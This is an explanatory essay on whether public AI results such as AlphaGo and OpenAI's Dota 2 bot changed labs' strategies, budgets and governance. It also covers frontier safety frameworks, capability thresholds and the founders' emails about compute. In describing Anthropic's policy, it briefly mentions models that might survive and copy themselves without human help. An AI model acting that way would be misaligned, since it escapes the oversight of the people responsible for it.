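# Which capability demonstrations changed AI labs' strategies and funding

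## How to tell whether a result changed a lab, and what thresholds promise

A capability demonstration is a result showing that an AI system can do something nobody had shown it doing before. Some are public, such as the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from the AI lab DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Others happen inside a company, on a model that outsiders won't see for months. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have often changed course around the time of such a result. They have reorganised, raised billions of dollars, held models back and written rules for releasing them.

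It is hard to establish whether the result caused the change, because a large decision at an AI company takes months of budgeting, hiring and negotiation. By the time the public sees a striking result, the decision that people later credit to it is usually under way. Executives still like to say that one moment changed everything, and that story is easy to retell.

### Four tests of cause

The first check is whether the decision-makers learned of the result before they acted. If a company opened talks with an investor in March and the result came in June, the result did not start the talks, though it may have raised the price. The lab that produced a result can know about it long before the announcement, while its rivals often learn of it from the announcement.

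Another test is whether anyone writing at the time gave the result as a reason for the lab's decision. Emails, board minutes and contracts are better evidence than interviews given years later, because a founder who is raising money has a strong incentive to say that one breakthrough made the future obvious. Court exhibits are especially useful, since the people who wrote them mostly did not expect strangers to read them. A result's absence from the records is weaker evidence, because most of what executives say to each other never becomes public.

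A result also usually coincides with other pressures that could produce the same decision, such as a competitor catching up, cash running out, or a falling-out between founders. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments of the preceding weeks that had underscored the growing risks: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting its safety rules. The headline linked the redrafting to the breach, while the article's own summary linked it to Astra, and either could be right. OpenAI also wrote of "expanding" its monitoring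 of models, so some of that work must have begun earlier.

Other labs serve as a rough control group, because every competitor can see a public result on the same day. If they all change course in the same way, the result is a plausible cause, though so is anything else they all saw. If only one changes, the explanation probably lies inside that company, such as its finances, its leadership or a plan it already had. The comparison is rough because the labs differ so much. A company that owns its data centres and earns billions from advertising can ignore news that would alarm a start-up.

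A result can affect a decision that a lab made before seeing it. A demonstration may bring an existing plan forward by a year or double its budget, which is a real effect but a smaller one than changing the lab's strategy.

### Who a result can persuade

A result changes plans by persuading people, and its three main audiences see different evidence. Researchers in the lab see raw test scores, including the failures. Investors see a demonstration and a growth chart. Rivals and governments see mostly what the company chooses to publish. So a result may not change the researchers' minds, because they expected it, but still persuade investors to put in money.

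Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it reviewed the safety rules it had first published in 2023. It had hoped that the rules would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rival companies would copy the rules, and that evidence of dangerous abilities would bring other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). By its own account, the first two hopes largely came true and the last mostly did not. Funders are not on that list, but the original policy involved them indirectly by promising that Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training (Anthropic, 2023). That short clause is important because a pause costs investors money.

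### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised to take stated measures if tests show that a model has reached it. The promise has value because the company makes it before any model reaches that level, when no product launch depends on the test results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a threshold for models that can give someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches this threshold.

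Companies can't safely test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon by letting one try, so researchers use indirect tests, such as exam questions and laboratory planning tasks, designed to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined the safety margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the dangerous level, and it promised to run them every time effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger point just after one round of tests. By the next round it is at four-sixths of the dangerous level, which leaves a margin of 1.5 times.

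That calculation is only as reliable as the sixfold margin it uses. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### The three main frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic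 committed to strengthening its security against theft before training such a model, and to deploying it only after experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop one further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative. The April 2025 revision kept two levels: High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development too. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides,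 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to the version list in its *Frontier Safety*. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. The three companies have since published several revisions between them. One of these, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also describes "alert thresholds", which flag a model that may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Smaller developers and other large firms also wrote frameworks. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight included conditions for halting development.

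Threshold commitments did not exist before 2023. OpenAI's 2018 Charter set out principles but did not tie any promise to a measured model capability. DeepMind had no written plan for what it would do if a model crossed a capability threshold when it built AlphaGo, and neither did OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Their conduct in those years shows how labs respond to results when they have no such rule.

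### What following the rule would look like

A company that follows its thresholds should behave differently from one that reacts to events, in ways that outsiders can partly check.

A lab that has set a threshold should act when it measures the ability, regardless of public excitement. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months. New safeguards should therefore follow an internal test, possibly of a model the public has never heard of, and a celebrated model that falls short of the threshold should not lead to new safeguards. Fixed intervals also make lapses visible. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days late.

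The company should also take the measure it wrote down. Anthropic's 2023 response plan was unusually specific. If the next level's security measures were ready, the company would apply them before continuing training. If they weren't, it would pause and work out whether the test had been too strict. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and consider deleting them. A company that does something else, even something stricter, is using its judgement, which may be wise but isn't evidence that the threshold caused the decision. Google DeepMind's version is harder to check because the company can choose the specific measures after a model reaches the level.

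A threshold concerns what a model can do, so a company following one should act the same way whatever its competitors do. Anthropic took this position in a 2023 footnote, which said it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when judging how much a model added to existing dangers, to avoid a race to the bottom. It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirms that these earlier commitments applied regardless of what other developers did, and explains why the newer ones don't.

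The other two companies promise somewhat less in their current texts. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms the change in risk and announces the adjustment. Google DeepMind may count the abilities and weak safeguards of other public models when it judges how much risk its own release would add. A company that invokes such a clause keeps its word, but what its threshold requires then depends on a competitor's launch, which is close to how labs behaved before they had thresholds.

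Last, the company should leave the rule alone as its models come near it. This is the hardest prediction to apply fairly, since all three companies said from the start that they expected to revise their frameworks. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board would approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, and the company would publish the change before acting on it. A revision is therefore not a breach, but loosening a requirement just as a model is about to trigger it is suspicious, because the point of deciding early was to decide while nothing was at stake.

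People learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, so honest reasons to rewrite it tend to appear just when rewriting it is convenient for the company. The timing of a change therefore doesn't show whether the company made it for honest reasons or for convenience. It helps more to ask whether the change made the next launch easier, and whether the company could have given the same reason a year earlier.

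### The fire-alarm argument

Thresholds are relevant to an older worry that no result would ever be clear enough to make people act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) based this argument on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person looked to the others to judge whether there was an emergency, but the others were trying to look calm.

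A fire alarm fixes this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argued that there would be evidence of approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, but never an alarm of this kind. When a machine first does something impressive, it may mean that machines are getting cleverer, or only that the task was easier than people thought. Chess turned out to be an example of the second, because the methods IBM's Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 were good for little else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were more general, but he conceded that anyone could argue the opposite in public and that no one could settle it.

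On this view, expertise doesn't help much in predicting breakthroughs either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The signs look obvious afterwards because by then we know which ones mattered.

The essay's argument concerns only agreement across a whole field that danger is near, and a company can invest billions in a new technique without it. The argument also allows for a smaller alarm. One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a more or less arbitrarily chosen advance might work as an alarm if people had trained to respond to it. A safety framework is roughly such a drill for one company. Its staff only have to agree that the model passed the test, even if they disagree about what the result means for the future of AI.

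Even that has proved difficult, because Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being sure whether they had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic could still turn on its own safeguards as a precaution, but this evidence was much less useful for convincing anyone else of the risk.

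## Go, 2016–2017: AlphaGo, DeepMind and China's AI plan

In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small London start-up, published a program that learned to play old Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. It tried moves more or less at random, then adjusted a neural network (a large mathematical function with many tunable numbers) to favour moves that had led to more points. This learning by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. DeepMind used the same design for seven games, and the program outplayed earlier software on six and a human expert on three. On 26 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying the company. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

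Publication of the Atari result can't have been the only reason Google bought DeepMind. Facebook had reportedly held talks to buy DeepMind and ended them during 2013, so a large buyer was probably interested before the paper appeared. DeepMind could also show its work privately, and it already had well-known backers, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. There is little evidence of the buyers' reasons. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, showed the Atari program in a TED talk in March 2014 and praised the way it learned by itself. The result clearly impressed him, but he was speaking two months after the deal, and competition from a rival bidder could explain much of the price.

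### How AlphaGo played

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The rules are short, but the board allows about 10^170 positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A chess program can look many moves ahead and get a fair idea of who is winning by counting pieces. Go has too many possible moves for that kind of search, and counting stones doesn't do much to show who is winning.

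*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. Given a position, a policy network picks out plausible moves and a value network estimates who is likely to win. AlphaGo first learned from games between strong human players. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins.

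During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which explores a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. The policy network kept the number of branches manageable, while the value network let AlphaGo evaluate a position without playing the game to the end. AlphaGo repeated this process many times before each turn, spending more effort on the branches that looked best, and then played the move it had explored most.

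DeepMind's AlphaGo had its first big win in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match that the public learned of only the following January. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player with 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be well placed. A stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen in May 2017. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the Seoul win came a decade before many experts had thought possible.

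### DeepMind's budget

If AlphaGo persuaded Alphabet, Google's parent company, to spend more on DeepMind, the lab's UK accounts should show higher spending. Staff costs, by far the largest expense, did grow very fast. They rose from £44 million in 2015 to £105 million in 2016 (Quartz, *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*), about doubled in 2017 (eFinancialCareers, *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London*) and doubled again in 2018 (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*). Growth slowed to 18% in 2019, based on figures in The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US$649m*.

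| Year | Staff costs | Revenue | Loss | Revenue plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105m | £40m | £127m | £167m |
| 2017 | £200m | £54m | £282m | £336m |
| 2018 | £398m | £103m | £470m | £573m |
| 2019 | £468m | £266m | £477m | £742m |

The losses for 2016 and 2017 are the pre-tax figures that Business Insider reported. Bloomberg gave £302 million for 2017, which is probably the loss after tax. The last column is a rough estimate of total spending. It is more useful than the loss because much of DeepMind's revenue came from Alphabet itself, for work such as cutting the cost of cooling its data centres. DeepMind kept expanding in 2019 even though its loss barely grew. Its spending rose by about £170 million, and Alphabet covered most of the increase by paying it more for research.

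DeepMind's staff costs grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2016, the year of the match, and more slowly in each of the next three years. Some of the people on the 2016 payroll must have joined or received offers before the match in March. This looks more like a lab that was already expanding quickly than one whose budget jumped because of a result. But the figures start in 2015, so they don't show how fast costs grew before AlphaGo. Annual accounts also make it hard to tell when hiring increased, because an employee who joins in November adds two months' pay to that year and twelve to the next. Growth might have slowed in 2017 if AlphaGo had lost. And Alphabet's managers could have known about the Fan Hui result in October 2015, before they settled the 2016 budget.

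DeepMind owed £1.04 billion by the end of 2018, due within a year. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported that Google's Irish subsidiary then cancelled a £1.1 billion loan along with the interest, and that DeepMind's parent promised at least another year of funding. The waiver is weak evidence of Alphabet's confidence, because DeepMind had already spent the money and Alphabet owned both the lender and the borrower. Alphabet had shown its commitment earlier, by continuing to lend while the losses grew. AlphaGo may have made that lending easier to defend to shareholders, but we can't establish that from these figures.

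DeepMind's later accounts can't settle the matter either, because by then its profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay it. DeepMind made a profit of £174 million in 2024, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, but all £1,325 million of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which also employed its staff directly.

### Research and independence

Hassabis gives the match a large role in DeepMind's choice of research. He says he knew as soon as AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for what he calls "our real goal", speeding up science. DeepMind began with protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

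Hassabis wrote this on his company's website ten years after the match, and he has good reason to link a famous game to a Nobel Prize. His phrase "real goal" suggests a smaller effect, because he already had that goal. AlphaGo probably convinced him that it was time to start on science, and it may have won him the freedom to do so. AlphaFold 2 also used little of AlphaGo's method. It learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and it didn't use tree search.

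The best-supported effect of AlphaGo on DeepMind's research is that the lab kept investing in the combination of learning and search that had won in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, without human games, and AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which learned to prove mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design.

AlphaGo's fame did not win DeepMind independence from Google. The lab's managers had been negotiating for more autonomy, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The lab had little bargaining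 power because it depended on Alphabet for loans and much of its revenue. Its success may also have hurt its case, since a company is less likely to let go of a lab it expects to need. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

AlphaGo's most famous supposed effect was on the Chinese government. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo's victories spurred AI in China much as Sputnik had spurred science in the United States. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 caused alarm that led to the creation of NASA and large subsidies for science teaching. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the Lee Sedol match and that the country fell into an AI fever overnight. Less than two months after Ke Jie's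 defeat, the central government issued a national AI plan.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI plan on 20 July 2017. The plan aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It called for the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) of output a year by 2020 and a trillion yuan by 2030. One market research firm had put the industry's output at 10 billion yuan in 2016 and expected about 15 billion in 2017, so the first target meant growing tenfold in three years. Elon Musk soon forwarded the news to colleagues at OpenAI.

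Kai-Fu Lee saw the excitement firsthand, but he was not present when officials wrote the plan, and as an investor in Chinese technology he had an interest in the boom he described. He also presented the 48% of the world's AI venture funding that Chinese investors supplied in 2017 as a response to the government's call. But the government made that call in the second half of July, when more than half the year had passed, so it could not have prompted the investments made before then.

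Better evidence comes from two professors who had advised on the plan and spoke to the New York Times. Quartz relayed their account in July 2017 without naming them, reporting that they said the Go defeats had played a part in the plan's ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites the same newspaper report for the claim that the match was a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* also credits the phrase to the newspaper. All three reports rest on the same two people, so the claim is less well attested than it seems. The professors were close enough to the plan to know, but they worked in a field that gained from it, and a defeat at Go made a good story for explaining the plan to a foreign reporter.

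The Ke Jie match took place only eight weeks before the plan came out, too late to have been its origin. Governments don't usually write a strategy running to 2030 that quickly. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 had involved some 2,000 officials, researchers and business managers, and scientists were publicly attacking a draft more than a year before the final version came out. The government had also added AI to its long-term innovation strategy months before the match, as MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* noted just after Ke Jie played.

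The Lee Sedol match, sixteen months before the plan, came early enough to matter. Yet Ding found plenty of activity that didn't depend on it:

- After the US Defense Department announced a new technology strategy in 2014, the Chinese military revised its own modernisation plans to put more money into AI.
- The government launched "Internet Plus", an industrial policy closely tied to AI, in 2015.
- Three government bodies released a robotics plan in April 2016, too soon after the match for the match to have prompted it.
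- The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared.

The timing of China's research "megaprojects" suggests that AlphaGo did not immediately change the government's priorities. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the government announced fifteen of these programmes, which bring substantial state funding. They included quantum communication and neuroscience but not AI, which the government added as the sixteenth only in February 2017. If the match had shocked officials into action in March, they could surely have included AI by July. But perhaps they had settled the list before the match, and added AI late because their response to it took time to pass through the bureaucracy.

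American policy may also have prompted China's AI plan. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI. Searches for AI jumped on Baidu, China's main search engine, and some analysts later noticed similarities between the reports and the State Council's plan. Ding suggests that Chinese planners may have used American policy as a template. AlphaGo could have made AI seem urgent while the White House reports showed officials what a national AI strategy looks like, but the available evidence can't separate the two effects.

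The evidence is firmer that the match got the attention of people in government. In April 2016, within weeks of the match, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command and decision-making. Participants included people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. The workshop's title mentioned the match, so the connection doesn't rest on an adviser's memory. A year later the authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's games, which suggests that they saw his likely defeat as a matter of national prestige. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" also reached their highest peak of 2016 right after AlphaGo's win, above the October peak, though they measure only public curiosity.

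### What the government spent

A Sputnik moment should also change budgets, as it did in the United States after 1957. The figures reported for Chinese spending were unreliable, though journalists in 2017 largely assumed that China's response was big. Axios wrote that China seemed to intend to spend far more than the United States on AI research. MIT Technology Review reported that the Chinese government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018, but this figure was probably a sales target. A government plan from 2016 had set a target of hundreds of billions of yuan for the size of the AI market by 2018, and 100 billion yuan was then worth about $15 billion.

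In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimated the Chinese central government's spending on AI research in 2018. They examined four funding channels and counted only non-military research that would meet the US government's definition of AI research. The total was $138 million: $82 million from megaprojects, $32 million from the national science foundation and $24 million from a programme for targeted research. US agencies put their non-military AI research in the 2020 budget year at $654 million, with another $319 million inside programmes classed under other headings.

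Colvin and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, and it could be far too low. The science foundation and the targeted programme together made up only about a tenth of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on non-military research in 2018, and outsiders can't examine most of the rest in the same detail. An earlier American estimate for three of the channels, which used looser rules about what counts as AI, ran from $211 million to $452 million. The largest announced sums came from "guiding funds", state-backed investment funds for which Colvin and colleagues put the upper limit at $6 billion in 2018. They left these out because the money isn't comparable with a research budget. For example, Tianjin's AI fund had by then been announced at $15 billion, but as far as they could tell, this was not an annual sum, was not specifically for research, did not come from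 the central government and was not actual spending.

The study also covers a single year. Without a matching figure for 2015, it cannot show whether central government spending on AI research rose after the match, let alone whether AlphaGo was the reason. The megaproject money is the most suggestive part, since AI became a megaproject only in 2017.

Chinese officials are the audience most likely to have changed course because of AlphaGo. They were already moving towards a national AI policy, and the match probably made them move faster and aim higher. There is good evidence that they paid attention to the match, fair evidence that it influenced the plan, and poor evidence that it changed how much they spent. The only people known to have linked the match directly to the plan are two advisers who spoke anonymously to one newspaper. The case that AlphaGo influenced Alphabet is weaker, because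 DeepMind's costs were climbing steeply anyway and its managers never got the autonomy they wanted.

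## Dota 2, 2017–2019: OpenAI's need for compute and its for-profit arm

Few of Alphabet's private discussions of AlphaGo have become public. We know far more about how OpenAI's leaders reacted to their first famous result, because lawyers filed the founders' emails as exhibits in a court case involving two of them. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In August 2017 its software beat a professional at the video game Dota 2, and in March 2019 the lab set up a company that could take investors' money. Compute, the computing power used to train AI, was important to both events, and the founders had understood before the match how much of it they would need.

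### Learning Dota by self-play

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, and players make thousands of small decisions in real time while seeing only part of the map. In Go, by comparison, a player sees the whole board and makes a couple of hundred moves at most.

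Like DeepMind's Atari program, OpenAI's bot learned by reinforcement learning, and it practised against itself. Many processor cores ran copies of the game with the bot on both sides. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, then adjusted the bot's neural network, and the improved version played the next games. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the practice never becomes too easy. More cores can also play more games, so adding compute gives the bot more experience. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, OpenAI Five, the later five-player version, played 180 years' worth of games every day, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 cores.

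On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, at Dota 2's annual championship. The win was impressive but narrow, because the bot played a much smaller version of the game. One hero faced another, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a single tower, which usually took minutes. The bot had no teammates to coordinate with, no choice among more than a hundred heroes, and little need for plans that pay off half an hour later. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, estimated that each experiment on the five-player game would have to be at least ten times larger.

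### The emails of summer 2017

OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk was suing the company. It chose emails that supported its side of the dispute, so others may give a different picture of Musk. The emails about compute are more trustworthy because the founders wrote them to report on their work, with no lawsuit in mind.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of machines, though well worth having, "play a less important role". His view had changed by 12 June 2017, when he sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, the first of a series of progress reports. He wrote that 95% of progress now came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 cores, even for the one-against-one game with extremely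 small neural networks, and the bot got better as the team added machines. Sutskever expected to solve that game in a month, but it took two. OpenAI had enough ordinary processors, but he wanted ten times as many GPUs within one to two months and said that without them the lab could not complete its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

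On 12 July Sutskever followed up with a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running it over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed that less than $10 billion worth of hardware could ultimately be enough. A nonprofit with a donor as rich as Musk could afford the first year, but hardly the years after it. Sutskever called funding the biggest piece outside the lab's direct control.

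He was also very optimistic. He thought robotics should be completely solved within three years, and that in as little as four there would be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm. Robotics was nowhere near solved by 2020. But the founders based their plans on what they believed in 2017, when rapid progress had convinced them that AGI was close and that reaching it was mostly a matter of hardware.

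Brockman met Musk the next day. They discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and then OpenAI's legal structure. That evening Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the lab, that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him. Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs. They had also decided, a month ahead, to announce the bot with a public demonstration around the August championship.

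On 21 July Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's new AI plan and suggested it was "Maybe another reason to change course," which implies that he already had at least one. Brockman replied the same day with a timetable: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown later date.

After the match, at 9:17 that night, Musk asked his co-founders to meet or talk the following afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event."

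The earlier emails make that email much weaker evidence that the demonstration changed OpenAI's strategy. Alone, it would be strong evidence, because the main funder wrote it within hours of the result and gave the result as the reason. But by 11 August the founders had been talking for a month about giving up the nonprofit form, and Brockman had proposed a date for the change. They already had "the next step" in mind, and the win determined its timing.

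The match may still have mattered a lot to Musk. In February 2016 he had written that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months to show that "we are for real", so that talented people around the world would take notice. The Dota win was that kind of result, though it took eighteen months. The week after a famous win would also have been a natural time for a founder to start asking investors for a very large sum.

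### What had changed the founders' minds

The most likely explanation is that Sutskever and Brockman had watched the bot improve as they added machines and concluded that whoever had the most compute would win. They could see this weeks before the bot played in public. By 12 July it had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, although people could still beat it by playing strangely.

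Brockman described the same experience in court in 2026. He testified that the first Dota bot trained on 16 cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the bot got twice as good each time (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). He said they kept expecting the gains to taper off, but they never did.

Brockman gave this account nine years later as a defendant, and he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The account helped his defense because it attributed OpenAI's search for investors to a need for compute rather than greed. His numbers fit the emails, at least at the start. Doubling 16 cores six times gives 1,024, so about six weeks of doubling would have brought the team to the level that Sutskever reported in June. The pace can't have lasted much longer,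 though, because another seven weeks would have taken them to OpenAI Five's 128,000 cores by early August 2017, a year too soon. It also isn't clear what it means for a bot to be "twice as good" at a game. I would therefore rely mainly on Sutskever's June report and treat the testimony as support for it.

The founders had other evidence besides Dota. In his July plan, Sutskever also cited Google, which had used a hundred times more compute than usual to automate part of the design of an image classifier, and Facebook, which had shown how to train a large model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600. A careful reader of those results might have reached the same conclusion without training a Dota bot. But Dota gave the founders direct experience of the effect, because each week's extra machines made a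 visible difference to the project.

The for-profit idea also predated OpenAI's launch, since Musk had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Personal gain played a part too. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. In his journal that year, which Musk's lawyers produced at the trial, Brockman asked what would take him to a billion dollars. The need for compute explains why the founders thought they needed so much capital, but it doesn't fully explain why they liked the idea of owning shares.

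In April 2018, Zilis told Musk in an email quoted by PC Gamer that the five-player bot was doing better than expected. Its rapid improvement was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

### Microsoft's refusal

The win did not persuade Microsoft, the company OpenAI most wanted as a funder, to pay for the next stage. OpenAI had been using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, under a 2016 deal that gave it $60 million of computing for $10 million. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent congratulations on the day of the match. Altman soon replied, proposing a partnership on the five-player game, which he told Nadella would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". He thought it would need about $300 million of computing at list prices.

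PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, was willing to lose some money on OpenAI and call it marketing. Then his team worked out that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, ten times the loss it had projected on the 2016 agreement, and he called the deal a "non-starter". Altman then offered to share technology with Microsoft's Xbox division in return for an extra $35–50 million in computing. The Xbox team liked the idea but was unwilling to cover that cost.

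Price was the main obstacle, but Microsoft's executives also doubted that Dota was worth paying for. The company's publicity staff understood from Nadella that it did not want stories about machines beating humans. By January 2018, five months after a win that OpenAI's founders had treated as historic, Nadella could see that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or partners. But he complained that Microsoft was just renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was highly sceptical that a breakthrough was imminent and worried mostly about what OpenAI would say if it left for Amazon.

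OpenAI ended up running the Dota project on Google's cloud, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 of the court documents. This was a strange outcome for a lab whose founders wanted to stop Google from dominating AI, and it shows how weak their position was without a rich parent company like DeepMind's.

This history seems to be contradicted by the proposed findings of fact from Musk's lawyers, which set out what their side would like the judge to conclude. The lawyers wrote that Musk had called Nadella in 2017 to ask for more discounted compute for Dota, and that "Nadella agreed." But the call took place in June, before the match and Altman's request. Musk had asked for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs. His email to colleagues afterwards was more cautious than his lawyers were nine years later. He wrote that Nadella would discuss the request with the cloud team and that there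 was "a good chance they will do it".

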